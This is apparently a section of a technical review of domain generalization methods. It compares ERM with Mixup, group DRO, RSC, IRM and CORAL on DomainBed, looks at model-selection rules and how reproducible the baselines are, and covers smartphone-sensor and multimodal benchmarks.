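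In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden confounders, unobserved variables that affect both the input and the label. They cite a study of 16 tabular datasets in which models that used every available variable did better on new domains than models restricted to likely causes of the label. The extra variables may carry information about the confounders, so discarding them to achieve invariance can lose useful information.

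Hidden confounders can also cause ERM to learn the wrong relationship between input and label. Reddy and colleagues give an example in which the label rises with the input within every domain but falls with it in a regression on the pooled data. They report similar behaviour from IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let a hidden variable equal $\mu$ throughout a domain, and let

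$$X=\mu+N(0,1),\qquad Y=X-2\mu$$

Within each domain, $Y$ rises by 1 when $X$ rises by 1. With equal amounts of data from two training domains, $\mu=0$ and $\mu=10$, the pooled regression has a slope of about −0.92. This line has the same loss in both domains. Any other line has a higher average loss, and therefore a higher worst-domain loss, so group DRO chooses the same line.

This line wrongly predicts what happens when $X$ changes within a domain, but its typical error in a new domain with $\mu=20$ is only about 2.2. A line with the correct slope of 1 and the best intercept for the training data is off by 30 there, because it doesn't account for the change in $\mu$.

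Adding the domain's average input removes the problem. The average of $X$ is $\mu$, so the rule $Y=X-2\bar X$ is exact in every domain. The rule needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from the test domain, but only at prediction time. Reddy and colleagues use summary statistics of this kind to recover the correct slope in their example, and Zhu and colleagues suggest unlabelled inputs as one source of information about a domain. Both approaches gain from information that none of the methods in the table at the start of this section uses.

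## How these methods compare with ordinary training

No theorem guarantees that these methods beat ERM on a new domain, so the evidence for them is experimental. The standard benchmark is DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built it because earlier papers used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, which made it hard to tell which methods helped.

The version of DomainBed published in 2021 has seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita, DomainNet and Rotated MNIST, which contains handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees. Its fourteen algorithms include ERM, inter-domain Mixup, group DRO with each training domain as a group, and RSC. Most of the others, such as IRM and CORAL, impose explicit invariance. The results do not cover SD, SAM or SWAD.

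For each algorithm and each held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, trained a network with each, and used a fixed rule to pick one. They ran this procedure three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in all. ERM got as much tuning as the other methods. Outside the digit datasets, every method fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with the same random changes to the training images. Twenty combinations seem to be enough, since for ERM on PACS a search over 100 gave 85.2% and the search over 20 gave 85.5%.

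### Three ways to choose a model

In ordinary machine learning, we choose hyperparameters on validation data from the same distribution as the test data. Domain generalization has no such data, so every rule for choosing a model contains an assumption about the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without such a rule is incomplete. They compare three rules, which are easiest to follow with the photographs in PACS as the held-out domain:

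- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of the paintings, cartoons and sketches, and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains three networks with each combination of hyperparameters. One trains without the paintings, one without the cartoons and one without the sketches, and each gets a score on the domain it missed. The combination with the best average score then trains a final network on all three domains. This assumes that domains are like random draws from one population.
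- Test-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on some of the photographs. This requires labelled data from the new domain, which the problem rules out, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and not a valid way to benchmark. To limit its advantage, they check only the last checkpoint of each run.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven datasets.

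| Training | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| Mixup, inter-domain | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| RSC | 66.1 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Mixup is practically tied with ERM, and group DRO and RSC are behind it under every rule. Mixup's largest lead is 0.6 points, which is consistent with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's statement that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. Their table contradicts that statement for CORAL, which leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation.

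The choice of model-selection rule changes ERM's average accuracy by up to 5.5 points, far more than the choice between ERM and Mixup does. Much of this difference comes from Colored MNIST. When colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the test domain, the training domains have 80% and 10% agreement. A network that learns colour from the first training domain scores about 10% on the second, and one that learns the reversed rule from the second scores about 20% on the first. A network that has learnt nothing scores 50%, so leave-one-domain-out validation selects it, and ERM's final accuracy is 50.0%. When the test domain has 10% agreement, colour predicts the label well in both training domains, and ERM scores 10.0%.

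Test-domain validation helps some methods on Colored MNIST much more than others. In the domain with 10% agreement between colour and label, it raises accuracy from 10.0% to 28.7% for ERM, from 10.0% to 36.8% for group DRO and from 10.2% to 58.5% for IRM. IRM can therefore resist the misleading colour, but only with settings that validation on the training domains does not select. SD's success on this dataset also relied on tuning with the test domain, so it is no reason to expect similar success when settings are chosen without test-domain data.

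### Where Mixup gains and loses

Mixup and ERM tie overall but differ on individual datasets. On OfficeHome, Mixup scored 68.1% to ERM's 66.5% and led on all four held-out domains. On DomainNet, it scored 39.2% to ERM's 40.9%. Both gaps are several times their standard errors and recur under all three selection rules. With 13 alternatives to ERM and seven datasets, a few such gaps could arise by chance. But Qiao and Low also found that Mixup beat ERM on OfficeHome in their experiments with noisy labels, so that small gain is probably real.

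Mixup's 1.8-point lead over ERM on TerraIncognita comes from one of the four camera locations, where Mixup scored 59.6% and ERM scored 49.8%. Mixup was level or slightly behind at the other three.

The tuning may not have been ideal for Mixup. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list a search range of 1 to 10,000 for $\alpha$, which would make most mixtures nearly even blends. They list the same range for the length of IRM's warm-up, so the range for $\alpha$ may be a misprint. If it is correct, smaller values of $\alpha$ might do better, as they did in the original ImageNet experiments.

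### Group DRO on DomainNet

Group DRO scored 33.3% on DomainNet, compared with 40.9% for ERM. This dataset accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point difference between their averages. The table gives accuracy in per cent on each held-out domain.

| Held-out domain | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 58.1 | 47.2 |
| Infographics | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Paintings | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| Quick drawings | 12.2 | 9.3 |
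| Real photographs | 59.6 | 51.6 |
| Sketches | 49.8 | 40.1 |

Chance is an unlikely cause, because the standard error of group DRO's average is only 0.2 points. Picking the wrong network from the search is also an unlikely cause, because choosing the network by test-domain accuracy raises the score only to 33.4%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not explain the gap. It may arise because group DRO spends too much of its training on the hardest domain, but this is only an inference. On a small dataset such as PACS, a network soon fits every training domain and the weights stop mattering. DomainNet is far larger, so the losses probably stay high and unequal, and group DRO keeps shifting weight towards one domain. If that domain is infographics, holding it out should shrink group DRO's deficit, and the deficit was smallest, at 1.3 points, when infographics was held out.

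The step size for the weights could make this worse. The published search range is 0.1 to 10, although the sample code in the same paper uses 0.001 to 0.1. If one domain's loss stays 1 above another's, a step size of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 150 in 50 steps. Logging the weights during training would show whether this happens. Reweighting may not be the only cause of the low DomainNet score, because IRM, which doesn't reweight domains, also scored only 33.9%.

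### A published gain that disappeared

RSC looked much better in its original paper than in DomainBed. Huang and colleagues reported 87.8% on PACS with a ResNet-50, 4.5 points above the ERM baseline of 83.3%. In DomainBed, RSC scored 85.2%, 2.6 points lower than in the original paper, and ERM scored 85.5%, 2.2 points higher.

Model selection probably explains part of the drop in RSC's accuracy, since Huang and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on the held-out domains. When DomainBed selects settings by test-domain accuracy, RSC recovers one point to reach 86.2%, but ERM reaches 86.7%.

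The baseline may have risen because of better image augmentation. Without augmentation, DomainBed's ERM scored 83.2% on PACS, almost the same as the figure Huang and colleagues took from earlier work. The change is clearest on sketches, where the published baseline was 70.6% but DomainBed's ERM reached 79.3%, slightly above RSC's 78.2%.

### What the negative result covers

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against reading too much into these results. They note that a broad claim that some algorithm does not beat ERM can't be proved, because it does not specify the experimental setting. They show only that many algorithms fail to improve much on ERM in their setting, and leave it to others to judge how relevant that setting is. They also say their results do not refute earlier work, since a stronger implementation of a competing method might still beat ERM.

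Near-ties are likely in this experiment, partly because many of the algorithms can behave like ERM at some hyperparameters, for example when a penalty's weight is close to zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, but three repetitions also give a test little power to detect small gains.

A tie with ERM doesn't mean that ERM is good. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say they don't know how far its accuracy is from the best achievable, or whether it is just as poor as every alternative.

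Some newer work argues on theoretical grounds that ERM is not enough. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the loss on a new domain by the training loss plus terms for changes in the class proportions and in each class's features. They point out that ERM reduces only the training loss. To control the feature term, they prove that the average distance between the features of the new and the training domains is at most

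$$\text{alignment loss}+\text{scatter}+R$$

where $R$ is the diameter of the feature space. But no two distributions in a space can be farther apart than its diameter, so this inequality holds however large the alignment loss is. It therefore gives no reason to think that reducing the alignment loss brings the domains closer. Their alignment method may still work, but the bound doesn't show that it should beat ERM.

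### Old scores in new comparisons

Running DomainBed in full takes a lot of compute, so researchers may copy its scores into new comparisons. Cha and colleagues did this to calculate SWAD's headline gain, but the gain is smaller when they compare SWAD with their own rerun of ordinary training (ERM).

The 2021 scores are also hard to reproduce exactly. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and seeds don't generate the same hyperparameter combinations that were used for the published results. A new random search should still give similar averages if the rest of the setup is the same.

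In practice the setup usually changes. The next table gives ERM's accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50 in four papers.

| Paper | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 |
| Cha and colleagues | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 |
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | 87.7 | 79.6 | 70.5 | 52.6 |
| Chen and Seghouane | 84.1 | 74.5 | 67.1 | 49.0 |

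The last row comes from *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), for which Chen and Seghouane retrained ERM and twelve other methods under one protocol. Their ERM scored 2.9 points higher than the 2021 result on TerraIncognita and 3.0 points lower on VLCS. Averaged over the four datasets, the two are almost equal, at 68.7% and 68.9%. Chen and Seghouane used fixed settings, such as a dropout rate of 0.5 and some label smoothing, whereas DomainBed used a random search, so the differences don't show that ERM itself has improved.

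Their results on TerraIncognita show why the baseline matters. Their method, which looks for a shared set of axes along which the features of every domain are uncorrelated, scored 47.4%. That is 1.3 points above the 2021 score for ERM but 1.6 points below the score from their rerun of ERM.

CORAL's position changed as well, from 1.4 points ahead of ERM on these four datasets in DomainBed to 1.8 points behind in the rerun. It might have recovered with its own tuning. Chen and Seghouane's table does not include Mixup, group DRO, RSC or SD, so we can't tell whether the positions of those methods would have changed too.

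### A better network or a better training method?

Changing the network often matters more than changing the training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ERM to train a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 was 5.3 points more accurate on average over the five datasets that use these networks. No algorithm in DomainBed beat ERM by as much as one point under the same selection rule, training-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained network on new domains depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet.

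An older paper that introduced a method together with a larger network may have reported a large gain that had little to do with the method.

The 2026 results are consistent with this, though they can't separate the effect of a network's size from the effects of its design and pretraining. Chen and Seghouane's method averaged 69.5% accuracy over four datasets with a ResNet-50, 72.8% with a vision transformer and 76.6% with a large state space model, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With the ResNet-50, the method was only 0.8 points more accurate than ERM. The larger networks also trained for twice as many steps. The transformer did better than the ResNet-50 on three datasets but worse on TerraIncognita, at 44.6% compared with 47.4%.

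ERM++, by Teterwak and colleagues, tests how well ordinary training performs with modern practices. It still minimises the average loss, but adds a warm-up for the classifier, controlled fine-tuning and parameter averaging. This makes it harder to say what counts as an improvement over ERM, because parameter averaging, for example, is the whole of SWAD but part of the baseline in ERM++.

### Smartphone sensors

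In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026), Napoli and Borin tested ERM++ and some of the methods discussed here. They trained networks to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from three seconds of motion data. They ran 410,400 experiments with four networks and thirteen training objectives, and selected models using only data from the training domains.

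The tests included group DRO and RSC but not SD or plain Mixup. Two of the objectives, SDMix and FIXED, build on Mixup. SDMix accounts for the meaning of the activities when mixing and encourages wide margins between classes. FIXED mixes features and also aligns them across domains, so it imposes explicit invariance.

One set of tests held out whole datasets, which differ in people, phones and procedures. Another held out a position on the body, such as the shin or the waist, with the same people and phones. The table's first two columns give the change in accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, averaged over all the hyperparameters tried. The last column gives the share of runs across both kinds of test that beat ERM.

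| Objective | New dataset | New position | Runs better than ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM++ | −0.8 | +1.1 | 52.9% |
| SDMix | −1.6 | +0.3 | 46.9% |
| FIXED | −2.2 | −0.3 | 44.2% |
| Group DRO | −1.6 | +0.4 | 39.9% |
| RSC | −3.8 | −0.3 | 39.0% |

These averages include runs with badly chosen hyperparameters. After hyperparameter selection, ERM++ beat ERM by 0.8 points on new datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant, and no other objective did better. On new positions, none of the objectives differed significantly from ERM. The two studies agree even though the images in DomainBed have little in common with motion data.

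Pretraining had a small and uneven effect. Napoli and Borin pretrained networks to match the time and frequency representations of the same unlabelled signal. Pretraining on the training domains raised accuracy on new positions by 1.9 points but helped little on new datasets. Pretraining on a separate collection of phone data was less reliable and lowered one network's accuracy on new datasets.

Combining methods gave larger gains. ERM++ together with a layer that adapts its filters to each input beat plain ERM by 2.9 points on new datasets. With pretraining added, the gain on new positions was 4.9 points. These gains are probably overestimates because, although Napoli and Borin chose hyperparameters and checkpoints fairly, they selected the best of 260 combinations of objective, pretraining and architecture by accuracy on the test domains.

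Choosing the checkpoint on training domains also loses accuracy. For the best combinations of all three components, the checkpoint chosen this way gave an average gain of 2.0 points on new positions, while the best checkpoint for the test domain gave 7.6. On new datasets, the gains were 2.3 and 4.3. Better selection rules might recover some of this difference, but not all of it, because each run had about 100 checkpoints and the best of 100 imperfect measurements will look good partly by luck. DomainBed avoids this problem by checking only the last checkpoint.

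### Does a larger shift favour these methods?

We might expect specialised methods to help more when the test domain is further from the training data, and the phone experiments offer some support for this. Napoli and Borin measured how easily a simple classifier could tell two domains apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.91 between body positions and 0.81 between datasets, so a new position was the larger shift by this measure. It was also harder for ERM, which was about 48% accurate on new positions and 68% on new datasets.

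Group DRO scored 1.6 points below ERM on new datasets but 0.4 points above it on new positions, which were the larger shift. RSC scored 3.8 points below ERM on new datasets and 0.3 points below it on new positions. The alternatives did better relative to ERM under the larger shift, although they mostly caught up with it rather than passing it. On MetaShift, LISA's lead over ERM also grew with the size of the shift.

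This is still weak evidence about severity, because the two phone tests differ in the kind of shift as well as its size. The test on new datasets also uses five training domains, while the test on new positions uses three. A cleaner experiment would increase one kind of shift in steps and keep everything else fixed.

### Models with several kinds of input

The other large benchmark of 2026, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, covers models that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to recognise actions, motor faults and sentiment. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, none of which is Mixup, group DRO, RSC or SD. The most similar to these four is CMRF, which adapts the idea of flat minima to networks with several types of input and also uses distillation.

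The gains over ERM in Dong and colleagues' tables look more than marginal, though the paper calls them that. In the main comparisons, three methods, including CMRF, have a higher mean accuracy than ERM on all ten combinations of dataset and input types. CMRF's lead averages 2.8 points. On motor faults, ERM scored 69.9%, CMRF 74.9% and the best method 78.2%. The tables give no error bars, but a method is unlikely to beat ERM in all ten comparisons by chance.

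The conclusion that no method is best everywhere is well supported. MBCD, for example, had the highest accuracy on kitchen videos with sound but did worse than ordinary training (ERM) on motor faults.

ERM's strong results in DomainBed may not extend to other kinds of data. These methods use information that pooled training ignores, such as whether one input dominates the others. We also can't tell from CMRF's results whether SAM would help, because CMRF's distillation step could account for the gain.

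All the methods are still far less accurate than the data allow. With video and sound from one dataset, the best method recognised 71.0% of actions in unseen domains, while a network trained on the test domain itself reached 92.8%.

### Why two kinds of test disagree

Group DRO does worse than ERM in DomainBed but much better in tests with known groups, such as those of Yang and colleagues. Mixup performs about as well as ERM in both kinds of test.

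Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. On CelebA with early stopping, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 63 points higher than ERM's, while its average accuracy was 2.8 points lower. ERM would therefore rank higher on the same test images if a benchmark reported only average accuracy.

Averaging over domains doesn't fully explain group DRO's results on DomainBed. If we score each dataset by its worst held-out domain instead, group DRO with training-domain validation beats ERM on two of the seven datasets, by less than a point each, ties on one and loses on four. So group DRO doesn't protect the worst domain when that domain is missing from training.

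This makes sense because group DRO can only reweight examples in its training set. On CelebA, it can give more weight to the blond men in that set. But when sketches are the held-out domain in PACS, it can only shift weight among paintings, cartoons and photographs. Giving more weight to the hardest of these helps with sketches only if sketches are hard for the same reason.

DomainBed also uses group DRO in a setting that gives it less opportunity to improve on ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take one batch from each training domain at every step, so their ERM already balances the domains. They use whole domains as groups, so a rare combination of label and background inside a domain gets no extra weight. Their search allows a weight decay of at most 0.01, whereas Sagawa and colleagues needed at least ten times as much on CelebA and Waterbirds, though with a different optimiser. DomainBed also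 selects models by average accuracy, which can rule out settings that help the worst group.
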